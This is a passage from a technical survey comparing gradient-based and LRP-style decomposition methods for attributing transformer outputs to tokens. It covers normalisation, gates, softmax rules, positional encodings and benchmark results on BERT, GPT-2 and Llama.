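The multiple depends on the gate's input $z$ and equals $2 + z(1 - \sigma(z))$, where σ is the sigmoid function. It is close to 2 at $z = 5$ but about −0.86 at $z = -3$, so there the total has the opposite sign to the output.

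In a Llama model, the MLP takes a normalised vector as input, so the normalisation below it cancels the doubled total from the gate when the gradient passes through. A method that corrects the normalisation but not the gate exposes the doubling, and can therefore produce a worse total than a method that corrects neither. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, so if its gates were plain products, a route through all of them would multiply relevance by $2^{16}$, or 65,536.

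### Curved activations can reverse the sign

GELU multiplies its input $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, so it resembles a gate whose value depends on the signal it scales. The gradient uses GELU's slope, while LRP uses the ratio of GELU's output to its input, which is $\Phi(z)$.

For large positive inputs, GELU's Gradient×Input is close to its output. At $z = 3$, Gradient×Input is 3.04 and the output is 3.00, but at $z = 1$ they are 1.08 and 0.84. SiLU behaves similarly. At $z = 1$, its Gradient×Input is 0.928 and its output is 0.731, and Mehri and colleagues use this difference to prove that SiLU does not conserve relevance.

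The two scores can have opposite signs when the input is negative. At $z = -1$, GELU outputs −0.159, and decomposition assigns this amount to the unit's input. The slope there is −0.083, so Gradient×Input gives (−1) · (−0.083) = +0.083. Below GELU's minimum, near $z = -0.75$, the slope is always negative, while the ratio of output to input remains positive.

The sign matters for every input to the unit. Suppose two inputs contribute 1 and −2, for a sum of −1. The last two columns show how the output would change if either input were removed.

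| Contribution | Gradient×Input | Decomposition | Output without it | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | 0.159 | −0.046 | +0.113 |
| −2 | 0.167 | −0.317 | 0.841 | +1.000 |

The two methods rank the inputs in opposite orders. Removing either input raises the output, so a score that predicts the effect of removal should be negative for both. Gradient×Input has the correct sign only for the contribution of 1, and decomposition only for the contribution of −2. Gradient×Input uses the curve's downward slope at −1, which is not part of the ratio used in decomposition. However, that slope poorly predicts the effect of removing the −2, because this is a large step from −1 to +1 and the curve turns upward in between.

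### Measured totals

Ali and colleagues tested conservation on two trained models. One classified film reviews from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. The other, a two-layer graph transformer called Graphormer, recognised handwritten digits from MNIST, with patches of each image as its nodes. For each example, they plotted the model's output score against the sum of the input scores, which they computed for the embeddings after adding the position information.

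When attention weights and LayerNorm divisors were held constant, the attribution scores summed to values close to the outputs on both datasets. The Gradient×Input sums matched the outputs much less well, and on MNIST they were almost anticorrelated with the score for the digit. Ali and colleagues call this surprising and consider it a major problem for reading Gradient×Input scores as shares of the output.

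In a model that normalises before each block, the anticorrelation may arise because the embedding scores add up to minus the total score of all the block outputs. If larger block outputs would strengthen the prediction, the embedding total is negative. The plots don't test this explanation.

The constant-weight scores also differed slightly from the outputs. Ali and colleagues suspect that biases in the linear layers caused this. Activation functions are another possible cause, because the method changed only attention and LayerNorm and used the ordinary gradient elsewhere. Arras and colleagues note that early versions of LRP for transformers had no rule for the activation function in the MLP.

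Mehri and colleagues measured such errors on seven image transformers, using the predicted logit for 100 photographs. The summed scores differed from the logit by an average of 8.3 for Gradient×Input and 6.2 for Integrated Gradients. Including bias scores with the ordinary gradient raised the error to 11.0. The error was 0.0 when they used conserving rules for all four operations and included the bias scores.

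Existing decomposition methods did not do well on this test. The average error was 13.6 for AttnLRP and 216.1 for CP-LRP, both larger than for Gradient×Input. Much of the CP-LRP average came from EVA2-S, a model with SwiGLU gates, where CP-LRP's error was 1,233 and AttnLRP's was 2.2. Repeated doubling at the gates could explain an error that large, but missing bias shares may also be part of the cause, since DecompX without its bias terms had an error of 911 on the same model and CP-LRP had an error of 139 on another. A method that conserves relevance in theory can therefore assign token scores whose sum is far from the logit.

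Scores can add up to the correct total without giving a useful ranking, so Mehri and colleagues also tested which operation matters most for the order of the scores. They started with conserving rules for every operation in EVA2-S, then switched individual operations back to the ordinary gradient. They measured how quickly accuracy fell when they removed the highest-scored image patches and how well the scores matched the outline of the object. Higher is better for both measures.

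| Operation with the ordinary gradient | Patch removal | Object outline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 79.4 |
| Activation | 74.0 | 79.3 |
| SwiGLU gate | 69.8 | 71.1 |
| Attention | 68.0 | 72.2 |
| Normalisation | 55.3 | 72.1 |
| Attention and normalisation | 63.6 | 66.2 |
| All | 50.9 | 51.5 |

Normalisation had by far the largest effect on patch removal, and the activation had almost none. Mehri and colleagues attribute the activation's small effect to units operating mostly where its curve is nearly flat or nearly straight. For the object outline, the gate mattered about as much as normalisation and attention.

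The operations also interact, so the losses for single operations can't be added. On patch removal, using the ordinary gradient for both attention and normalisation worked better than using it for normalisation alone. These scores came from an image model and combined information from every layer, so the findings may not apply to token scores in GPT-2 or Llama. For text classifiers, though, Ali and colleagues likewise found that changing the rule for LayerNorm helped more than changing the rule for attention.

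## Decomposition as the gradient of a partly frozen model

Conserving rules can be implemented with ordinary backpropagation. Ali and colleagues noticed that Gradient×Input returns their LRP scores if attention weights and LayerNorm divisors are treated as constants. The prediction stays the same because each constant keeps its value from the forward pass. In the backward pass, a constant's derivative is zero, so the gradient omits every path through it.

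In PyTorch, a single call to `detach()` freezes a quantity in this way. Arras and colleagues extended the method to AttnLRP and proved for each rule that it returns the LRP scores. It also computed AttnLRP scores faster than a toolbox that calculates every layer's relevance explicitly, almost twice as fast on BERT-base and about 1.6 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B.

### The rules and their proofs

Let $[c]_{\text{fr}}$ denote a frozen quantity $c$. The relevance of any number $z$ in the network is $R(z) = z\,\partial y/\partial z$, with the derivative taken in the partly frozen model. Linear layers need no change because LRP-0 and Gradient×Input already agree there.

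For LayerNorm, the software freezes the standard deviation:

$$\hat z_k = \frac{x_k - \mu(x)}{[\sigma(x)]_{\text{fr}}}\,\gamma_k + \beta_k$$

The remaining steps subtract a mean, multiply by fixed numbers and add a bias. Together they form a linear layer, so the proof for linear layers applies. The same change to RMSNorm gave scores of 0.849 and 0 in the earlier example with input (3, 4).

In an attention head, a weight $a$ multiplies a value $v$. CP-LRP freezes the weight, so the product is $\hat p = [a]_{\text{fr}}\,v$ and its derivative with respect to $v$ is $a$. Therefore

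$$R(v) = v\,a\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial p} = p\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial p} = R(p), \qquad R(a) = 0$$

The value receives all the relevance and the weight receives none.

An activation function $g$ has one input and one output, and LRP passes relevance through it unchanged. This is the identity rule. To reproduce it, the software writes the output as the input times a frozen ratio:

$$\hat g = z\left[\frac{g(z)}{z}\right]_{\text{fr}}, \qquad R(z) = z\,\frac{g(z)}{z}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial g} = R(g)$$

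The ratio is undefined at $z = 0$, but GELU and SiLU output zero there, so the software can freeze the whole output without losing any relevance.

AttnLRP's half rule for a product of two signals freezes half of the result:

$$\hat p = \tfrac{1}{2}ab + \left[\tfrac{1}{2}ab\right]_{\text{fr}}, \qquad R(a) = a\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}b\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial p} = \tfrac{1}{2}R(p)$$

The calculation for $b$ is the same. Halving the derivative cancels the doubling that ordinary Gradient×Input produces for products.

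### What freezing leaves out

The proofs make it possible to write down the exact difference between the two kinds of score. Let $F(x, c)$ be the partly frozen model, where $c$ lists all the frozen quantities. The real model is $y(x) = F(x, c(x))$, because it recomputes those quantities for every input. By the chain rule,

$$x_i\cdot\frac{dy}{dx_i} \;=\; x_i\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} \;+\; \sum_c \frac{\partial F}{\partial c}\left(x_i\cdot\frac{dc}{dx_i}\right)$$

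The left-hand side is Gradient×Input, and the first term on the right is the decomposition score. For "report" in the Impressionists sentence, the first term is the amount its embedding adds to the gap between "has" and "have" when the attention weights, divisors and activation ratios are held at their current values. The sum covers how "report" influences those weights, divisors and ratios.

A decomposition score is therefore a derivative of $F$, not of the language model. The two functions have the same value at the sentence being explained but generally differ elsewhere. With attention weights, divisors, activation ratios and any gates frozen, $F$ has only linear steps, so the scores exactly predict how $F$ responds to changes of any size. Gradient×Input uses the derivative of the language model itself, which reliably predicts only the effect of small changes.

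Having a frozen form doesn't show that a rule is good, because almost any rule has one. Arras and colleagues prove that the rule using only positive contributions does. Their modified neuron is $\hat z = z^{+}\,[z/z^{+}]_{\text{fr}}$, where $z^{+}$ is the sum of the positive contributions. For the earlier neuron with contributions of 6 and −2 and a bias of 1, $z^{+}$ is 6 + 1 = 7 and the frozen ratio is 5/7, so the first input gets 6 × 5/7 ≈ 4.29, as before.

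More generally, suppose a rule assigns a fraction $s_i$ of the output $z$ to each nonzero input $x_i$, and the fractions add up to 1. Then

$$\hat z = \sum_i x_i\left[\frac{s_i\,z}{x_i}\right]_{\text{fr}}$$

has the right output and returns exactly those fractions. This works even for an absurd rule that gives everything to the first input. The reason for choosing particular fractions has to come from somewhere else.

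### CP-LRP and AttnLRP

CP-LRP and AttnLRP handle normalisation and activations in the same way but attention weights differently. CP-LRP freezes the attention weights, so queries and keys receive no relevance. Ali and colleagues accept this and point to LSTMs, where giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate had worked better than gradient scores.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that excluding the softmax from the backward pass sidesteps the problem of attributing a nonlinear operation. Their method sends half of each product's relevance to the attention weight and then through the softmax to the matching score, where the half rule divides it between query and key. Researchers can also use this method to study the key and query layers inside an attention block, which CP-LRP doesn't allow.

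For the softmax, let $s_i$ be the matching scores for one query and $a_i$ the resulting weights. The AttnLRP rule is

$$R(s_i) = s_i\Big(R(a_i) - a_i\sum_j R(a_j)\Big)$$

Arras and colleagues show that AttnLRP's softmax rule is ordinary Gradient×Input, so AttnLRP, a decomposition method, uses a gradient method inside every attention head. The derivative of $a_j$ with respect to $s_i$ is $a_i(1-a_i)$ if $i = j$ and $-a_i a_j$ otherwise. Multiplying by $s_i$ and by $\partial y/\partial a_j$, summing over $j$, and replacing $a_j\,\partial y/\partial a_j$ with $R(a_j)$ gives the rule.

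| Step in the model | Gradient×Input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation divisor | Derivative | Frozen | Frozen |
| Activation | Slope | Frozen ratio | Frozen ratio |
| Attention weight × value | Full product to each | All to the value | Half to each |
| Softmax | Derivative | Not reached | Derivative |
| Query × key | Full product to each | Not reached | Half to each |

The softmax rule does not conserve total relevance. Achtibat and colleagues explain the missing relevance as the effect of a hidden bias. If all $n$ matching scores are zero, the softmax still outputs weights of $1/n$, much as a linear layer outputs its bias when its inputs are zero. They see no such bias in RMSNorm or in a product of two signals, since both output zero for zero inputs, so they require strict conservation for both. The principle is consistent, but it means that AttnLRP token scores may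 not sum to the target value even in a model without bias parameters.

### A token that only steers attention

The difference matters most for a token that affects the output only by drawing attention away from others. Suppose an attention head attends to two tokens. Token A has a matching score of 2 and a value of 0, while token B has a matching score of 0 and a value of 1. The softmax gives them weights of 0.881 and 0.119, so the output is 0.119. If A were absent, B would get all the weight and the output would be 1.

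| | A's value | A's matching score | B's value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0 | −0.210 | 0.119 | −0.091 |
| CP-LRP | 0 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| AttnLRP | 0 | −0.105 | 0.060 | −0.045 |

B's matching score is zero, so all three methods give B a score of zero. CP-LRP is the only method whose scores add up to the output. It is also the only one that gives A a score of zero, because it freezes A's weight at 0.881 and A's value is 0.

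Gradient×Input does include the steering. Raising A's matching score lowers the output at a rate of 0.881 × 0.119 = 0.105, and multiplying by the score of 2 gives −0.21. AttnLRP gives half of this because the half rule sends only half of the relevance to the attention weights. AttnLRP halves the amount again at the next step, so A's key and the query each receive about −0.05. Under Gradient×Input, each receives the full −0.21. A's token score from steering is therefore four times as large under Gradient×Input as under AttnLRP.

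Neither attribution is close to the −0.881 that leave-one-out would give for removing A. One reason is that both compare A's matching score with zero, and A would still receive attention with a matching score of zero. Setting the matching score to zero makes the attention weights equal and raises the output by 0.38, to 0.5, while removing A raises it to 1.

Another reason is saturation. If A's matching score were 10 instead of 2, A would take almost all the weight and the output would be about 0.00005. Removing A would still raise the output to 1, but Gradient×Input would give A's matching score only about −0.0005, and AttnLRP would give it half that. The more of a head's attention a token takes, the less of this effect appears in its score.

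The zero point for matching scores is also arbitrary, because a softmax depends only on the differences between them. Scores of 3 and 1 give the same weights as scores of 2 and 0, but with 3 and 1, Gradient×Input assigns −0.315 to A's score and +0.105 to B's. This doesn't necessarily affect the token scores. If the extra 1 comes from a bias in the keys, the additional amounts go to the bias and cancel there, so the shares that reach the embeddings don't change.

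*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the softmax rule may introduce two errors. One arises when the matching scores are equal, so that the softmax gives every token the same weight. The paper argues that LRP then spreads relevance to tokens that should not receive it. If the scores are all exactly zero, however, the AttnLRP formula multiplies by them and assigns them no relevance, so the spreading can come only through the values.

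Their other concern is that the derivative is a poor guide when matching scores are large but similar. The weights then look nearly uniform, even though removing one token could change the output a lot. You et al. also found that skipping the softmax, as CP-LRP does, brought scores in BERT closer to leave-one-out. The steering example shows that this can't hold for every head.

### The argument from conservation

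Ali and colleagues prefer the frozen model because its scores are conserved. They assume that an explanation should give each input's share of the predicted score. As the insurance example showed, such an explanation suits only some questions.

Given this premise, the shares and the bias terms must, by arithmetic, add up to the target. The next premise, that every layer and component must pass on exactly the relevance it receives, is stronger. Conservation at each step guarantees the correct total but isn't necessary for it, since Integrated Gradients has the right total without any rule for individual layers. Ali and colleagues describe the layer-wise requirement as particularly strong. Its practical advantage is that it shows which component causes an error.

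The remaining premises, that attention and LayerNorm break conservation under Gradient×Input and that freezing restores it, are both theorems. So someone who wants conserved shares can't use plain Gradient×Input on a transformer. But this doesn't prove that the frozen model gives the right shares, because many other divisions also conserve the total.

For the head with tokens A and B, CP-LRP divides the output of 0.119 into 0 for A and 0.119 for B. The Shapley value adds the tokens one at a time and averages each token's effect on the output over the two possible orders. If A comes first, it adds nothing and B then adds 0.119. If B comes first, it adds 1 and A then subtracts 0.881. The averages are −0.44 for A and 0.56 for B. Both divisions sum to the output, but only the Shapley value gives A a nonzero share.

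Achtibat and colleagues make the same objection themselves. They write that many decompositions satisfy conservation, and that a faithful one should also approximate the characteristics of the original function as closely as possible. To find such decompositions, they use Taylor expansions around a reference point. For products, they show that both a Taylor expansion and the Shapley value with a baseline of zero give each factor an equal share. The Shapley shares are equal because the product stays at zero until the last factor is added, and each factor comes last equally often.

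Achtibat and colleagues' derivation of the frozen divisor is less convincing by their own standard. They expand the normalisation around zero, where the divisor is only $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and an input variance of 1, the linear term is about a thousand times larger than the layer's real output. They arrive at the identity rule only because they then drop the leftover constant or reassign it to the input, either of which restores the correct total. The expansion shows that the rule fits into the framework, but is weak evidence that it approximates the function. They also cite their experiments here, which are better support for freezing the divisor.

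### Regrouping a product

Another objection is that the results of rules for individual steps depend on how the software groups those steps. You et al. show this for the half rule with the product 2 · 3 · 4 = 24. If the software first multiplies 2 by 3, the last step is 6 · 4. The 6 and the 4 each receive 12, and the 12 assigned to the 6 is then split equally, so the 2 and the 3 receive 6 each. If the software first multiplies 3 by 4, the last step is 2 · 12, and the 2 receives 12 instead of 6.

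| Method | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half rule, (2 · 3) · 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Half rule, 2 · (3 · 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient×Input | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The function, its output and its gradient are the same in both cases, so the half rule violates implementation invariance. The ε-rule violated it earlier because of the stabiliser, but here the stabiliser is zero.

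Freezing the gates avoids this ambiguity. If the 4 is the signal and the other two numbers are gates, the 4 receives the whole 24 under either grouping. But multiplication is symmetric in the three factors, so someone has to decide which one is the signal.

To test the effect in a trained network, You and colleagues built two small attention models without a softmax. Such models multiply queries, keys and values directly, so one could compute $(QK^\top)V$ and the other $Q(K^\top V)$. The models shared all their weights and recognised handwritten digits with 85 per cent accuracy. You and colleagues scored each pixel of the 14 × 14 images and compared the results with leave-one-out, which set one pixel at a time to zero.

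| Method | Correlation between the two versions | Correlation with leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 and −0.07 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 for both |

A correlation of 0.79 means that changing the order of two matrix multiplications noticeably changed the scores. The two versions have identical weights, and the order is chosen for efficiency, independently of what the model learned. That makes it hard to defend the difference by saying that LRP explains the network's computation and not just its function.

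The problem has fewer ways to arise in standard transformers. A softmax sits between the query-key product and the multiplication by the values, so software can't regroup the three. Merging a fixed weight matrix with its neighbour is also harmless when the stabiliser is zero, because the modified gradient passes through both arrangements identically. You et al. suggest that standard attention may still violate invariance for certain operations, but their experiment doesn't demonstrate this.

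One remedy is to agree on a canonical form, a standard way of writing the network, before applying the rules. Researchers already do this for image networks by merging batch normalisation with the preceding convolution. For the product of three numbers, the canonical form could be a single step with three factors. Achtibat et al.'s general rule gives each of $N$ factors the fraction $1/N$, so each of the three gets 8, the same as under Integrated Gradients. You et al. propose treating larger parts of an attention block as one unit in the same way, but leave developing such a method to future work.

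The experiment also shows that an invariant method can consistently give unhelpful scores. Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both versions and still disagreed with leave-one-out. The negative sign of its correlation should be read with caution, because You and colleagues divided each set of scores by its sum, which reverses every sign in the set when the sum is negative. A rule that depends on the arrangement, meanwhile, may work well for the one arrangement that people actually use.

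### Rules for every tensor operation

The choice of arrangement matters more with recent software. LRP toolboxes usually define a rule for each type of module, such as an attention block, and need new code for each new architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) instead defines rules for 47 elementary operations, including addition and matrix multiplication. Its program, DynamicLRP, follows the graph of operations that PyTorch already records for computing gradients.

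The 47 rules covered 31,440 of 31,465 operations (99.92 per cent) across 15 models, including GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B and Mamba. This figure measures how much of a model the program can process, not whether the rules are good.

The derivative of addition is 1 for each input, so PyTorch doesn't store the two numbers it added, but an explicit LRP rule needs them to calculate their shares. DynamicLRP postpones this calculation until it finds, further along the graph, stored values from which it can reconstruct the missing ones. Lee and Millan Arias call the placeholder for the postponed calculation a promise. Modified Gradient×Input doesn't need promises, because the derivative passes through the addition unchanged and the multiplication by the input happens only at the end.

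For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest splitting relevance between the two inputs in proportion to their absolute values. An input that lowers the sum then gets a share with the same sign as one that raises it, as with the similar rule that Bach and colleagues rejected. The shares also depend on how a longer sum is grouped. Suppose a model computes 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 and the result has a relevance of 2. The 3 receives 0.6 if the model computes (3 − 2) + 1, but 1.5 if it computes 3 + (−2 + 1).

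| Rule and grouping | Share of 3 | Share of −2 | Share of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute size, (3 − 2) + 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Absolute size, 3 + (−2 + 1) | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| LRP-0, either grouping | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The last number ranks first in one arrangement and last in the other. LRP-0 doesn't have this problem because regrouping a sum doesn't change the contributions. A transformer's residual stream is one long sum, so this choice could affect every layer.

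DynamicLRP nevertheless did well in tests. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, the highest-scoring token was in the labelled answer 93.7 per cent of the time for RoBERTa-large, a BERT-type model, and 95.1 per cent of the time for Flan-T5-large. On an image transformer, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP in a test that masks patches in order of their scores. For that comparison, Lee and Millan Arias skipped the softmax and sent relevance only through the final product in each attention block, so the result is not evidence for AttnLRP's softmax rule.

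### Relevance for positions

Transformers receive word order through positional encodings, which the rules so far ignore. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier LRP methods therefore lose part of the relevance. They propose scoring token-position pairs and provide rules for the common types of positional encoding.

GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each word vector. The scores can't add up to the target if a method reports only the word vector's share. Bakish and colleagues split each entry's relevance between the two vectors in proportion to what each contributes to that entry. If the word contributes 3 and the position contributes 1 to an entry with a relevance of 2, their shares are 1.5 and 0.5. The original transformer calculated its position vectors with sine and cosine functions. Bakish and colleagues' method treats those values as a fixed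 table, so it can apply the same rule.

This loss depends on where the earlier method stopped. Ali and colleagues computed their scores for embeddings that already included position information. Each score therefore includes both shares, so dividing it and adding the parts back together gives the same score.

Llama models use rotary encoding, which rotates every query and key in each layer by angles that increase with the token's position, rather than adding a position vector. The matching score then depends on the distance between two tokens. Existing LRP methods treat the rotation as a fixed weight matrix. This needn't change the total relevance, because weight matrices never receive relevance of their own. For these models, Bakish and colleagues instead construct a simplified task that depends heavily on position and show that the usual rules explain it poorly.

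The remedy treats the rotation as a factor in a product and applies the half rule. The position receives half the relevance of the rotated query and half the relevance of the rotated key, separately for each layer. The remedy therefore has to build on a method like AttnLRP, because CP-LRP assigns no relevance to queries and keys.

The final step adds up only a token's positive shares over all layers and both parts, so relevance is no longer conserved. For example, if the word contributes 3 and the position contributes −1 to an entry with a relevance of 2, their shares are 3 and −1, and the filter raises the total from 2 to 3. The filter would also discard negative relevance of the kind AttnLRP assigned to token A for drawing attention away from B. Bakish and colleagues introduced it because negative contributions in the final layers can otherwise cancel the positional relevance.

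They compared the results with AttnLRP in tests that mask tokens in order of their scores. The table gives the area under the activation curve in one of these tests, where higher is better.

| Model and task | AttnLRP | Positions only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| Llama 3 8B, multiple-choice questions | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| Llama 3 8B, next word | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |

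The combined method is ahead each time, though only by a small margin for next-word prediction. More surprisingly, the positional shares alone do about as well as AttnLRP. But with rotary encoding, those shares are half of the relevance of a token's query and key, which depend on both the word and its position. A high positional score may therefore mean that the word itself affects attention, not that its position mattered.

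Much of the gain also seems to come from how the method adds up its scores. When Bakish and colleagues removed the separate positive-only sums for each layer, the result for film reviews fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP. On image transformers, the combined method was clearly better when they masked the least important patches first, but slightly worse than AttnLRP in half of the comparisons when they masked the most important first.

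## How far the token rankings differ

Arras and colleagues computed both kinds of score for the same sentences and checked the rankings against grammar. A method does well in their test if it ranks a verb's subject near the top, as ALTI-Logit did with "report" in the Impressionists sentence.

### A test with a known subject

The sentences come from Wikipedia. Each has one to four misleading nouns between the subject and a present-tense verb. These nouns all differ from the subject in number, as the plural "Impressionists" differs from the singular "report". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose the wrong form.

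Arras and colleagues used an automatic parser from the software library spaCy to find the subject of each verb. They discarded about 1,200 of the original 29,985 sentences, mostly because the parser did not find an ordinary subject, and then a few hundred more that did not suit a particular tokenizer. That left 28,472 sentences for BERT, 28,602 for GPT-2 and 28,629 for Llama. The target was again the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. They tested two sizes of each model. All six chose the right form for 92 to 97 per cent of the sentences, and the analysis included only those sentences.

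The top-2 hit rate, the simplest of the four metrics, is the share of sentences in which a token of the subject has one of the two highest scores. The table shows this rate for the smaller model of each family.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| Gradient norm | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
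| Gradient×Input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

Random scores do worse on BERT because its inputs are longer. BERT fills in a missing verb from the words on both sides, so half of its inputs have 28 tokens or more. GPT-2 and Llama get only the words before the verb, so their median inputs have 8 and 9 tokens, respectively.

On GPT-2 Small, Gradient×Input found the subject no more often than random scores did. One possible reason is that GPT-2 normalises before each block, which can make a token's Gradient×Input score differ from what the token contributes. But Llama models also do this, and Gradient×Input did better than chance on them, so this can't be the whole explanation.

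On BERT-base, the gradient norm tied with AttnLRP on one metric and scored slightly higher on another, but on Llama-3.2-1B it barely beat random scores. Results from BERT are therefore a poor basis for choosing a gradient score for a newer model.

The best decomposition method also depends on the model family. ALTI-Logit scored highest on both GPT-2 models and AttnLRP on both Llama models. Among the larger models, ALTI-Logit scored 0.885 to AttnLRP's 0.779 on GPT-2 XL, but 0.614 to AttnLRP's 0.885 on Llama-3.2-3B. Arras and colleagues could not explain this reversal, since the families share most of their components.

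In their example heatmaps of five sentences for Llama-3.2-1B, ALTI-Logit gave high scores to the subject but also to the special token that marks the beginning of the text. If that is typical, the marker often takes one of the top two places and leaves only one for the subject. This might explain some of ALTI-Logit's drop, but not why AttnLRP overtook CP-LRP. Llama's gated MLPs are another difference between the families. Switching the rule for each operation separately, as Mehri and colleagues did with an image model, could show whether the gates matter here.

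### Metrics that change the order

The other three metrics use more of the ranking, or the scores themselves. Mean reciprocal rank gives a sentence 1 point if a subject token ranks first, 1/2 if the best one ranks second, 1/3 if it ranks third, and so on. Relevance mass is the share of all positive scores that falls on the subject. Sign accuracy counts a subject token as correct if its score is positive, and any other token as correct if its score is zero or negative. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B:

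| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Relevance mass | Sign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.814 | 0.387 | 0.382 |
| ALTI-Logit | 0.623 | 0.288 | 0.359 |
| CP-LRP | 0.533 | 0.221 | 0.244 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.407 | 0.183 | 0.512 |
| Gradient norm | 0.366 | 0.151 | 0.127 |
| Random scores | 0.326 | 0.127 | 0.501 |

ALTI-Logit and CP-LRP had the same hit rate but different mean reciprocal ranks. AttnLRP, the best method, put the subject among the top two tokens in 88 per cent of the sentences, but its relevance mass shows that more than 60 per cent of its positive relevance went to other words.

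Sign accuracy moves Gradient×Input to the top. On GPT-2 Small the change is greater still: ALTI-Logit falls from first place to fourth, and Gradient×Input rises from last to first. (Arras and colleagues write that "Gradient" did best on this metric, but in their table the best method is Gradient×Input.)

The reason is that most tokens in a sentence are not the subject. Suppose a sentence has eight tokens, one of which is the subject. A method that gives the subject a score of 10 and every other token 0.1 ranks the tokens perfectly, but its sign accuracy is only 1/8. Random signs would get about half of the tokens right. A method that gave every token a negative score would get 7/8 without finding the subject.

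The gradient norm is never negative, so it gets only the subject tokens right. Its accuracy of 0.127 is therefore the average share of tokens that belong to the subject. Gradient×Input scores about 0.5, which is chance level. Decomposition methods fall below 0.5 because they give positive scores to many tokens outside the subject. On BERT-base, where the subject makes up about 4 per cent of the input, AttnLRP's accuracy of 0.376 means that it gave positive scores to roughly 60 per cent of the remaining tokens.

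Positive scores outside the subject aren't necessarily mistakes, since other words can also favour the correct form. Arras and colleagues conclude that the assumption behind the metric is inadequate, and they base their comparison on the other three metrics.

### Which word is the right answer

The remaining metrics also depend on the labels. Ferrando and colleagues built a similar benchmark when they introduced ALTI-Logit, but labelled the first subject in each sentence as the correct one. In "When the reviews appear, the author of the books reads them", that would make "reviews" the right answer for "reads", although its subject is "author". With those labels, ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank on GPT-2 Small was about 0.60. Arras and colleagues measured 0.81 and attribute the difference to the labelling error. That difference is about twice the gap between ALTI-Logit (0.808) and CP-LRP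 (0.706) on the same model.

The corrected labels still contain some parser errors. The five example sentences for Llama-3.2-1B also don't match the description of the dataset, because their labelled subject comes directly before the verb, with no misleading noun in between. A method could succeed on such sentences just by favouring the last token.

Even with perfect labels, the test assumes that a model that chose the right verb form relied on the subject. There are good reasons to think it usually did. The misleading nouns all differ in number from the subject, so copying the number of the nearest noun would fail. Always choosing the plural would succeed in only 67 per cent of the sentences, whereas GPT-2 Small was right in 92 per cent. But other words can also indicate the subject's number, including an article such as "a", a determiner such as "these" or an earlier verb with the same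 subject. BERT can also use the words after the gap.

*Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) found evidence for the assumption in older recurrent networks. The networks did better on agreement the more LRP scored subjects above other words, and worse on constructions where the scores did not separate the subject from the rest. This shows that the scores are related to something the networks need for the task, but it can't validate LRP independently, since Hao used LRP to find out which words the networks relied on.

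*diagNNose* (2020), which presents a software library for analysing language models, reports a case that fits the same pattern. DistilRoBERTa, a small BERT-type model, chose the wrong verb form for a sentence whose subject was "athletes". In a decomposition of the logit, "athletes" contributed too little to outweigh the other words' negative contributions. Wrong predictions like this one would make poor test cases, because the subject evidently did not decide the outcome.

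*Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (2021) proposes a test that relies on a weaker assumption. An attribution method passes if it gives the subject a higher score for the correct verb form than for the wrong one. Other words may contribute more than the subject without affecting the result, so the test does not show where the subject ranks. For methods whose scores can be subtracted, such as Gradient×Input and LRP-0, passing means that the subject has a positive contrastive score.

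Ranking the subject high far more often than chance supports both the method and the assumption, because a method that uses no information about grammar has few other ways to find the subject. A low score is harder to interpret. For example, saturation could make the gradient norm do badly on the test even if it measures the model's sensitivity correctly.

Tests with other kinds of known answers are less developed. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses a curated dataset with distracting text, on which gradient-based and attention-based methods got negative scores on the paper's alignment metric. The paper uses this metric to promote its own attribution method, so the result needs confirmation from an independently designed test.

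### Rankings on realistic prompts

The rankings also differ on prompts with no agreed answer, which make up most prompts. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes that Alibaba's Qwen3 models made on standard benchmarks. Its attribution target was the logit of the wrong token minus the logit of a better alternative.

In one case, a user asks for a travel itinerary for Japan in Shakespearean style, with no commas. The model begins "In the land of thy golden halls" and then writes a comma. Tan and colleagues asked why the model preferred the comma to "and". A standard gradient score gave the most weight to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", whereas AttnLRP and CP-LRP emphasised "not allowed" and "commas".

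Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that the gradient score is less faithful. The LRP rankings are closer to what a reader would expect, but the model broke the rule. It may have given the instruction too little weight, or the word "commas" may have made a comma more likely. It may also have put the comma there because Shakespearean verse often has one, in which case "Shakespearean" would be a sensible answer. The rankings alone don't show which of these happened.

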